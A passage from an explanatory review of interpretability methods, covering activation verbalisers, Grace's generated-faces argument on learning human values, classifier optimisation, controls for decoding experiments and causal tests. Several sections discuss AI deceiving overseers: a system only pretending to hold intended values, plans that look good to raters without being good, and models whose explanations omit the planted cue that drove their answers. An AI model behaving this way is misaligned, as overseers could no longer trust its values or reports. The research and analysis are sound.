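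The experiment shows that a reconstruction score can be nearly normal even when almost every claim is false. Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn, as in a private code. A few correct details may also account for most of the score, because Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when it had to invent everything else. They found some support for the second explanation when they trained an autoencoder with only the last paragraph of each initial description, which deals with the final token. It still explained 67 percent of the variance.

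They used one fairly small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. They report that claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate, with 64 percent of claims about themes plausible, 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. That autoencoder explained only 61 percent of the variance. The share of variance explained isn't directly comparable across models, but a higher share doesn't guarantee more accurate descriptions.

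### What the verbaliser already knows

A true description can also mislead. Li and colleagues ask in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026) whether such descriptions reveal anything specific to the model under study. Lek and colleagues cite this paper for the finding that descriptions can reflect what the verbaliser itself learned in training.

Suppose an activation contains only the name of the Eiffel Tower, and the verbaliser writes that the text concerns a landmark in Paris. A source-support judge might accept this correct statement as a reasonable inference, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the activation contains the city. The reconstruction score may not reveal the mistake, because the reconstructor also encodes the tower's location and can learn to produce the same vector whether or not the description mentions Paris.

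Changing a description and observing the model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the rabbit, is a better way to find out whether the model uses the information. But replacing the rabbit with a mouse could have pushed the model towards a new ending even if the activation contained nothing about the planned rhyme, because the reconstructor supplied the direction. A stronger test would also remove the rabbit's direction without adding a mouse and check whether the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit". The researchers changed every reference to the rhyme at once, so their result supports the description's general theme more than any single claim in it.

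## Generated faces as evidence that a network has learned a human concept

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also used generated images to argue about what future networks will learn. One step in the argument that superhuman AI systems threaten human survival is that a system trained towards human values would end up with slightly different ones, and that even a slight difference could make the future nearly worthless. Grace answered that networks already learn what human faces look like extremely well, and might learn values equally well. This takes the inference behind the noise test much further, from recognisable pictures to a grasp of human values, one of the most complicated concepts people have.

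### A face without a nose

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that value is fragile, because leaving a single component out of a description of human values could ruin the result. A description without boredom, for example, might favor a future that repeats one otherwise perfect moment again and again. Grace objects that removing a component doesn't show what a small error would do. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face either, but networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. In her view, leaving out boredom is a mistake people make when they write down human values from memory, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose.

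Katja Grace's evidence came from This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows faces generated by a GAN. She included eight of them without picking the best, and wrote that almost none of the site's faces were obviously abnormal, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo. "If AI learns my values as well as it learns what faces look like", she wrote, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* closely restates the argument. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* reports that Garfinkel similarly asks why systems that can recognise faces and fly helicopters shouldn't be able to understand human preferences. His example involves recognising faces rather than generating them, a difference that became important in the replies.

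Grace's comparison with faces applies only if training doesn't accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. She writes $d$ for the distance between human values and the values that a system learns. She expects $d$ to shrink with more training data, but accepts that it could be far too large in a system that was pretending.

The generated faces are good evidence that learning from many examples doesn't tend to drop an essential part, but weaker evidence that the generator has a concept of a face. Every face in its training photographs had a nose, so it could learn to draw noses without learning what separates faces from everything else, and it may have no way to tell a face from a shoe. A system that chooses between outcomes has to tell good ones from bad ones, which is a different skill from producing typical good ones.

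### The "faciest possible thing"

Critics of the analogy objected that a network's "faciest possible thing" wouldn't look like a human face. Defenders replied that setting every number in a generator's latent code to zero produces its most probable face, which looks perfectly ordinary. They showed one such image from a GAN called StyleGAN2-ADA.

The two sides were describing different operations. The defenders decoded $z=0$, the point where the prior is densest. The critics had in mind a classifier that gives every image $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how much it looks like a face, and a search for

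$$x^*=\arg\max_x s(x).$$

The search can start from any image and repeatedly change the pixels in whatever way raises the score. It needs no generator, and nothing keeps the image close to real photographs.

The picture at $z=0$ shows that a generator need not break down at its most probable code. This is mildly impressive, since typical codes in a high-dimensional latent space lie far from zero. But this result doesn't answer the critics, because probability density measures how common something is, not how good an example it is. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. Similarly, the most probable essay under a language model might be a single word, or one word repeated many times if the length is fixed. The most probable code also doesn't necessarily give the most probable image, because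 a generator that stretches the latent space around that code spreads the probability there over more images.

The critics' prediction is plausible, though one of them admitted not having tried the search. Training uses a limited range of images and does little to control the classifier's scores on others. A search for the highest score will find images that the classifier gets wrong, much as choosing a perturbation deliberately reveals a dangerous direction that random noise misses.

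The same error rate can therefore be harmless in one system and disastrous in another. Suppose a network scores plans, and one plan in a million is a harmful plan that it mistakenly scores higher than any good one. A system that picks one plan at random will pick one of these about once in a million attempts, but a system that scores ten million random plans and carries out the highest-scoring one will pick one more than 99.99 percent of the time.

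Defenders answered that nobody generates faces by maximising a classifier's score, because it works badly. Critics replied that this supported their argument, since a face generator only has to imitate its training data, while a network that scores outcomes is meant to help a system find outcomes with high scores. The defenders' best response was that Grace had claimed that learned models don't leave out anything important, not that classifiers withstand this kind of search. It also isn't obvious that a safe system needs a score that could withstand an unlimited search.

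Whether the search matters depends partly on what kind of AI systems people build. Elsewhere in the same post, Grace argues that businesses may prefer systems that pursue goals in limited, predictable ways to ones that maximise a single measure of success. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* treats this as a central question. It expects maximisers if superintelligent systems arise by explosively modifying themselves, and considers less goal-directed systems more likely if AI systems gradually build their successors within a large economy.

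### Planning by sampling

Some defenders proposed that an AI system could also plan by sampling. A diffusion model would generate realistic plans, and a classifier would steer it towards good ones, as classifiers can steer image generators towards a requested subject. If $p(x)$ is the probability of plan $x$ under the generator and $p(g\mid x)$ is the classifier's probability that the plan is good, steering with weight $w$ aims at the distribution

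$$p_w(x)\propto p(x)\,p(g\mid x)^w.$$

With $w=0$, the system does not use the classifier. With $w=1$, by Bayes' rule, it samples plans in proportion to their probability given that they are good. As $w$ grows, the classifier's score has more influence, and sampling turns into maximising that score.

For example, take an ordinary plan that the classifier rates at 0.5 and a bizarre one that it wrongly rates at 0.99. Let the generator consider the ordinary plan a million times more probable. The odds of the bizarre plan against the ordinary one are then

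$$10^{-6}\times\left(\frac{0.99}{0.5}\right)^w.$$

At $w=1$, the odds of the bizarre plan over the other are about two in a million. At $w=20$ the two plans are almost equally likely, and at $w=30$ the bizarre plan is nearly 800 times as likely as the other. The generator and classifier are the same in each case. Defenders accepted that too high a weight gives bizarre images, but considered this a poor setting that a designer can avoid.

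The critics replied that a low weight also has a drawback, because it keeps the system close to typical plans, while the best plan for a hard problem may be very unusual. One critic predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces, no matter how it was steered with a face classifier. The prediction is useful because it distinguishes the two positions, but the critic didn't report a test.

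Defenders expected that the generator could learn new kinds of plan from its own simulated outcomes, and that designers could keep retraining the classifier alongside it. This may work, but the classifier would have to judge plans unlike those people have assessed. Generated faces are weak evidence of how well it would do this, because a face generator only has to produce faces like those in its training data.

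### Knowing human values and acting on them

Another objection applies even if an AI system learns human values accurately. A very capable system would understand them, as it would understand chemistry, because the knowledge helps it predict the world. It wouldn't necessarily try to promote them. A perfect description of human values inside a system would show that the system contains the information, but not that it uses it.

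Defenders replied that a learned model of human values could supply the system's goal. On this view, the hard part is getting an accurate enough model before the system is too powerful to correct. They cited Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data could fully mark out. If that is the problem, networks' success at learning fuzzy categories from examples is encouraging. Critics remembered a different emphasis, and said that people worried about AI had long expected systems to understand human values without caring about them.

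Both sides can agree, without settling the history, that networks learn complicated categories better than many people expected before modern deep learning. The critics' best remaining point is that networks may come to understand "good" well enough only after they have become hard to change. Generated faces can't show when a network will reach that understanding, or which of its many learned concepts will guide its actions.

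Another objection is that the training data for faces and plans differ. A face generator learns from photographs of faces, and it succeeds if its output looks exactly like such a photograph to everyone. Training a system to make good plans often relies on human judgments of the plans, and a plan can look good without being good. If raters are equally likely to approve an honest plan and a deceptive one, training on their approval won't favor the honest plan. More data of the same kind won't help, because it only makes the network better at predicting approval.

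One critic added that deception is unlikely to arise in a face generator, since modelling human judges is much harder than drawing a face. For complicated human behaviour, modelling the judges could be only slightly harder than producing the behaviour, or even easier. Defenders suggested testing systems in closed simulations, where deception could do no harm, and noted that networks trained to imitate people playing Minecraft hadn't shown this problem. That is weak evidence about much more capable systems. But the objection shows only that raters can approve of plans that aren't good, and how often this happens depends on how well they can check the plans.

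### Looking for shoe height in two autoencoders

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some support to the optimistic reading of the faces. It holds that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts, because the world can be summarized compactly in ways that help predict many things. Even if the hypothesis is true of trees and faces, it may not be true of values, which could depend on details of human evolution and culture that a network would not otherwise need to learn.

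A small experiment from a 2022 research sprint tried to find the same human concepts in two different models. The researchers defined a concept by a function that reads its value from a code. Let $l_1$ and $l_2$ turn an observation $o$ into the codes of two models, and let $c_1$ read the concept from the first code. The models share the concept if there is a function $c_2$ for which

$$c_1(l_1(o))=c_2(l_2(o))\quad\text{for every observation } o.$$

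The introductory example was a row of ten cells with moving red and blue circles. One model recorded the circles' positions and the direction in which the blue ones moved, so $c_1$ could find the direction by reading the last number of the code. The other model gave each cell one of six states, two of which meant "blue, moving right" and two "blue, moving left", so $c_2$ had to search all the cells for one of these four states.

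If the second model's code determines the observation exactly, $c_2$ always exists, because one can recover the observation and pass it to the first model:

$$c_2(z)=c_1\big(l_1(l_2^{-1}(z))\big).$$

The researchers note that this is a strong assumption. The definition also requires little, since even an encrypted code satisfies it for every concept. It doesn't guarantee that either code has a direction for the concept.

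The researchers then looked for such directions in two variational autoencoders trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes and shoes. Both models had 20 coordinates, but the smaller one usually used only 5 of them and the larger one 10. They chose two concepts, a shoe's height and brightness. To find the height direction, they took a picture of a shoe, rounded its pixel values to remove the texture, and made a second copy with two extra white pixels on top. The difference between the codes of these two pictures gave the direction.

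In the smaller model, moving along this direction made the shoe taller, and it had roughly the same effect on an unaltered real shoe. The effect was only local, because moving far enough in any direction produced images that matched no human concept. In the larger model, the shoe became brighter as well as taller. The method may have contributed to the brightening, because adding white pixels to a picture also makes it slightly brighter.

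The researchers tried to separate the two concepts by finding a direction for brightness and making the height direction perpendicular to it. This failed, and the result depended on how they had brightened the shoe. A simple example shows one way in which it can go wrong. Suppose a decoder draws shoes with height $z_2$ and brightness $z_1+z_2$. The direction $b=(1,0)$ changes only brightness, while $h=(1,1)$ raises height by 1 and brightness by 2. Removing the part of $h$ that lies along $b$ gives

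$$h-b=(0,1),$$

which is perpendicular to $b$ but still raises brightness by 1. Subtracting $b$ twice gives $(-1,1)$, which raises height and leaves brightness unchanged. The right amount to subtract depends on what the decoder does with the code, and the angle between the two directions doesn't reveal it. A reader of the experiment suggested finding this amount by trial and error while watching the pictures, which would work in the example and might work locally in a real model.

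The researchers judged the pictures by eye and used very few shoes. They also found the directions separately in each model from the same pair of pictures, so they never tested whether a concept learned from one model's codes could predict the height of new shoes from the other model's codes. Both models could draw recognisable shoes, but the researchers couldn't isolate even a property as simple as height in the larger one.

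## Controls that make a decoding count as evidence

The researchers who looked for shoe height judged a handful of pictures themselves, knowing what they hoped to see. A noise test gives much firmer evidence if the experimenter fixes the procedure in advance, compares the results with those from codes that hold no information about the input, and has other people judge the outputs.

### A protocol for handwritten digits

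Suppose an encoder turns images of digits into codes of 512 numbers. A careful test of how much of a digit's identity survives noise could go as follows.

1. Pick test images at random, with equal numbers of each digit, from images that played no part in training.
2. Measure the distance from each code to the nearest code of a different digit, and choose a range of noise levels on that scale.
3. Add the noise and decode each disturbed code once.
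4. Shuffle the disturbed codes among the images and score the outputs again.
5. Give a copy of the encoder random weights, train a new decoder on its codes, and repeat the test.
6. Train a second decoder for the original encoder on different images, and decode the same disturbed codes with it.
7. Mix all the outputs in random order and ask people who haven't seen the inputs to name the digit in each one.

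New test images matter most if a classifier, rather than a person, reads the codes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a flexible enough classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise in codes that contain no information about the concept. It can do this on the images it was trained on, but it should do no better than chance on new ones.

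The distance from a code to the nearest code for a different digit shows whether the noise could have changed the digit. Noise typically moves a code by about $\sigma$ in any one direction. If the neighbour is at distance 20, reaching the halfway point with $\sigma=0.5$ would take a draw 20 standard deviations from the mean. With $\sigma=5$, it takes a draw of at least two standard deviations toward the neighbour, which happens about 2.3 percent of the time for each neighbour at that distance. Correct digits at $\sigma=0.5$ are therefore almost no evidence about how the codes are arranged.

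Shuffling leaves the output pictures the same and changes only their pairing with the inputs. The share of outputs that look like digits therefore can't fall, but the share that viewers match to the right digit should drop to about 10 percent. If the matching share stays well above that, information about the inputs is reaching the outputs by some route other than the code.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating controls of this kind many times. The paper takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. If $m$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as well as the real codes, the p-value is $(1+m)/(B+1)$. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

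The second decoder helps to show which parts of an output come from the code and which the decoder adds. Giulivi and colleagues compared two decoders by eye on four pictures, but one can instead count how often the decoders produce the same digit. Suppose viewers name the right digit for 80 percent of each decoder's outputs. If the errors were independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, both decoders would produce the same wrong digit for only about 0.4 percent of the codes. A much higher rate would mean that the noise has made some codes resemble those of other digits, or that both decoders have the same bias.

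The test is stricter if the second decoder's training images include no 8s, but if that decoder then produces no 8s, the reason may only be that it can't draw them.

Viewers who know the answer tend to find it in the picture, so the experimenter should show them only the output and have them choose among all ten digits. The experimenter must also track who drops out. In Giulivi and colleagues' survey, a website alternately assigned people to heat maps or decoded pictures, but 58 people finished the survey with heat maps and only 40 with decoded pictures. If 18 more people had finished with decoded pictures and had guessed, the success rate on the classifier's mistakes would have been about 32 percent instead of 35.

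### Turning recognition into bits

The viewers' answers give a lower bound on how much information the disturbed code contains about the digit. Let $C$ be the encoded digit, $G$ a viewer's guess and $e$ the share of wrong guesses, and suppose there are $K$ equally common classes. Before anyone sees the output, the uncertainty about $C$ is $\log_2 K$ bits.

To limit what remains after the guess, imagine learning the truth in two stages. Finding out whether the guess is right takes at most

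$$h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\ \text{bits}.$$

If it is right, there is nothing left to learn. If it is wrong, which happens with probability $e$, the digit is one of the $K-1$ others, and naming it takes at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits. Subtracting both amounts from the original uncertainty gives Fano's inequality:

$$I(C;G)\ \ge\ \log_2 K-h(e)-e\log_2(K-1).$$

With ten digits and 80 percent correct answers, this is $3.32-0.72-0.63\approx1.97$ bits.

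The guess depends on the output, the output on the disturbed code $z'$, and the disturbed code on the original code $z$. None of these steps can add information about which digit the encoder received, so

$$I(C;z)\ \ge\ I(C;z')\ \ge\ I(C;G)\ \ge\ 1.97.$$

The code therefore contained at least 1.97 of the 3.32 bits needed to name the digit.

The code may have contained all of them, because a poor decoder lowers the viewers' accuracy without changing the code. If the decoder returns smeared images and viewers are right only 20 percent of the time, the bound falls to 0.06 bits. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an extreme example of information that disappears in the last step. A model computes a score for each possible answer but always picks the first answer, so its choices contain no information about which answer is correct, even though the second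 answer's score determines this exactly.

Fano's inequality also ignores any pattern in the mistakes. If viewers confuse each digit with only one other, such as 3 with 8, the same 80 percent accuracy corresponds to 2.60 bits. One can estimate the information from a full table of true digits and guesses, but small samples inflate the estimate. With 100 answers in a table of 100 cells, the estimate would average well over half a bit even if everyone guessed at random. The bound requires only the accuracy, though that is uncertain too. If viewers are right for 80 of 100 outputs, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent, and at the lower end the bound is only about 1.5 bits.

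### Choosing the best of five

The bound holds only if the code is the sole link between the input and the output. An experimenter who generates several outputs and keeps the one most like the original creates another link. If a single sample matches by luck with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples matches is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p=0.1$ and $n=5$ this is $1-0.9^5\approx0.41$. Ten samples would raise it to 65 percent and twenty to 88 percent.

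A decoder that ignores its code and draws one of the ten digits at random matches the input 10 percent of the time, and Fano's inequality correctly gives zero bits. If the experimenter shows viewers only the best of five outputs, the viewers' accuracy rises to 41 percent, and the same formula gives 0.47 bits even though the code contributed nothing. Shuffled brain recordings could produce convincing reconstructions in the same way.

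The calculation assumes independent samples, so choosing among five hardly raises the score if the decoder returns nearly the same picture every time. Choosing without access to the original, for example by keeping the sharpest picture, adds no information about the original, but it can make the decoder look better than it usually is. The simplest remedy is to score every sample, or one chosen at random. An experimenter who keeps the best of five can apply the same rule to shuffled codes, and should then count only the improvement over 41 percent.

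### Encoders that have learned nothing

A noise test can succeed even when the encoder has learned nothing. If the code is just a fixed rotation of a digit's pixels, a decoder trained on noisy codes can undo the rotation and, at moderate noise, return a clean digit that is usually the right one.

Untrained image networks can also preserve much of the information in their input. In *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained decoders for two versions of the image classifier VGG16, one with trained weights and one with random weights. The decoders reconstructed photographs better from the random version, and the gap grew in deeper layers. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) had also reported closer reconstructions from an untrained VGG network than from a trained one.

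He et al. suggest that a classifier learns to discard details that don't help it separate the classes. The size of the code must also matter, since even the deepest layer they tested has 115,200 numbers, about three quarters as many as the photograph.

*UniSpace* (2026) took SigLIP2, a network trained to match images with captions, and replaced its first layer, which turns small squares of the image into numbers, with a random one. All the later layers stayed frozen. A new decoder reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.66 decibels from the last layer, compared with 20.96 for the original network, which corresponds to less than half the squared pixel error. The later layers were evidently already able to pass on detail. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Next*, attributes this ability in similar encoders to residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

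Reconstruction quality is therefore a doubtful way to rank encoders. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) compares well-known image networks this way and concludes that those trained on purely visual tasks have better codes. Its scores compare the content of the pictures as well as their pixels, so an untrained network might score badly, but we can't know without including one in the comparison.

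An untrained encoder can also fail the test. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that its architecture with random weights produced only uniform grey fields. A failure like this is evidence that the trained encoder's concepts are meaningful only if the decoder had a chance to learn the untrained encoder's codes.

With text, this control can overturn a seemingly secure result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using codes from BERT, an early language model, and from 100 copies with random weights. The classifiers did clearly better than chance on every layer of the real BERT, but on no layer did they do significantly better than on the random copies. This is probably because words such as "excellent" indicate that a review is positive, and even random layers preserve information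 about which words it contains.

The same paper also describes a case where training made a difference. The task was to predict the locations of places from their names using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The model's word embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. With random layers on top, this fell to 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers ended clearly higher. The evidence of learning is the trained layers' margin over the random ones, which is much smaller than their margin over guessing.

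Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with verbal descriptions of concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with trained and random weights, then had a language model describe what each direction responded to. In the larger models, the descriptions predicted where a direction would be active about equally well whether the weights were trained or random. But directions from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in deeper layers. A score for how well people or models can describe a concept does not measure this difference.

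### When encoder and decoder share a mistake

The round-trip check can miss errors even without added noise. Suppose an encoder gives 3s and 8s the same code and merges the other eight digits into four more pairs. For each code, the decoder draws one of the two digits, and the encoder turns the drawing back into the same code. The round trip is perfect, but viewers name the right digit only half the time.

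Fano's lower bound is also well below the true information in this example. The code identifies which of five pairs the digit belongs to, so it contains $\log_2 5\approx2.32$ bits about the digit, but the bound at 50 percent accuracy is only 0.74 bits.

An encoder may also recover the right code from a picture that people see as something else. A decoder could in principle cause this by putting hidden patterns in the picture, like those that made a classifier label a dog a lion.

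The risk is greater if training rewards the decoder for passing the check. In Giulivi and colleagues' decoder, the match between the two codes carried 40 percent of the total weight in the training objective. They had good reason to include it, because a decoder trained only to match the photograph might learn to restore it even where the classifier had misread it. But a good round-trip score then partly measures how well the decoder learned to match the codes. Verbalisers trained on such a score confabulated more as the score rose. A better check would encode both the output and the original input with a separately trained network and compare those two codes.

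### Information that a model uses

A decoding can pass all these checks and still reveal information the network doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't say a model "encodes" a concept just because a classifier can find it. Many classifiers can be equally accurate while using different directions, and the model may use none of those directions. Testing whether it does requires an intervention, like the one that removed windows from generated bedrooms.

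Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, intervened with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. They used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into squares and computes an activation for each one, plus one that summarises the whole image. They trained it to count up to ten black shapes, which it eventually did without error.

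1. Run the network on an image with two shapes, A and B, and save its activations. It answers 2.
2. Run it on the same image without B. It answers 1.
3. Repeat the run without B, but at one layer replace the activation for A with the one saved from the image with both shapes.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

Shape A looks the same in both images, but when Huang and Chang replaced its activation in the middle layers, the answer changed from 1 to 2, so the activation for A also carried information about the rest of the image. Simple classifiers predicted the count poorly from these activations. In the final layers, classifiers predicted it from the shapes' activations with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

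A decoder trained on the final activations might draw the right number of shapes from information that the network has stopped using. In the standard design, the classifier takes only the summary activation as input, so the network doesn't use the other activations after the last layer. The middle layers don't seem to hold an exact count. In a test with three shapes, copying one activation into an image with a single shape changed the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The experiments covered one model and 20 pairs of images, which is enough to show that a network can contain information without using it, but not how often this happens.

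The layers where information is easiest to read can also differ from those where it has an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that one direction in Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, was informative across a wide range of early layers. Changing that direction had by far the clearest effect at the fifth layer, which hadn't stood out in the classifier results.

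A model may use a piece of information even if an intervention on it has no effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still copies the input. The output does depend on A, but only setting A to 1 when the input is 0 reveals this.

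An intervention that has an effect needs controls of its own. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether language models' explanations of their answers depend on what caused those answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had endorsed a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

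In Llama-3.2-3B, a linear model could predict how the activations changed with the named option, accounting for 95.5 percent of the variation on new questions. Eftekharizadeh then removed the corresponding direction $v$, scaled to length one, from an activation $h$:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v.$$

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that a removal like this should take out all of the targeted information and nothing else. Removing the direction shifted the model's predictions for the start of its explanation by 0.28 percent of the shift that naming a different option would cause. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and larger than the effect of removing random directions with the same covariance as real activations.

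For a stricter control, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. Removing this direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, even though the scrambled labels no longer identified the named option. The two removals changed the activations by similar amounts, so a larger edit can't explain the result. The rules, fixed in advance, required the control to reproduce clearly less than half of the effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore concluded that this experiment hadn't established that the explanation used the named option, though it may still have done so in some other way.

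Another model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the criterion when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the direction with its value for a different option. But this edit was almost three times as large as the one with scrambled labels, which could explain the stronger effect. The final test also needs new data. In the same model, removing the direction had a clear effect on the questions Eftekharizadeh used to settle the design, but not on those kept for the final test.

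One could test a digit classifier in the same way. A certain change to an activation might turn a separate decoder's picture of a 3 into an 8. The experimenter would make that change inside the classifier and count how often its answer switches from 3 to 8, then repeat the test with a change of equal size found from scrambled labels. If the real change switches the answer much more often, this is evidence that the classifier uses the difference visible in the decoded pictures.
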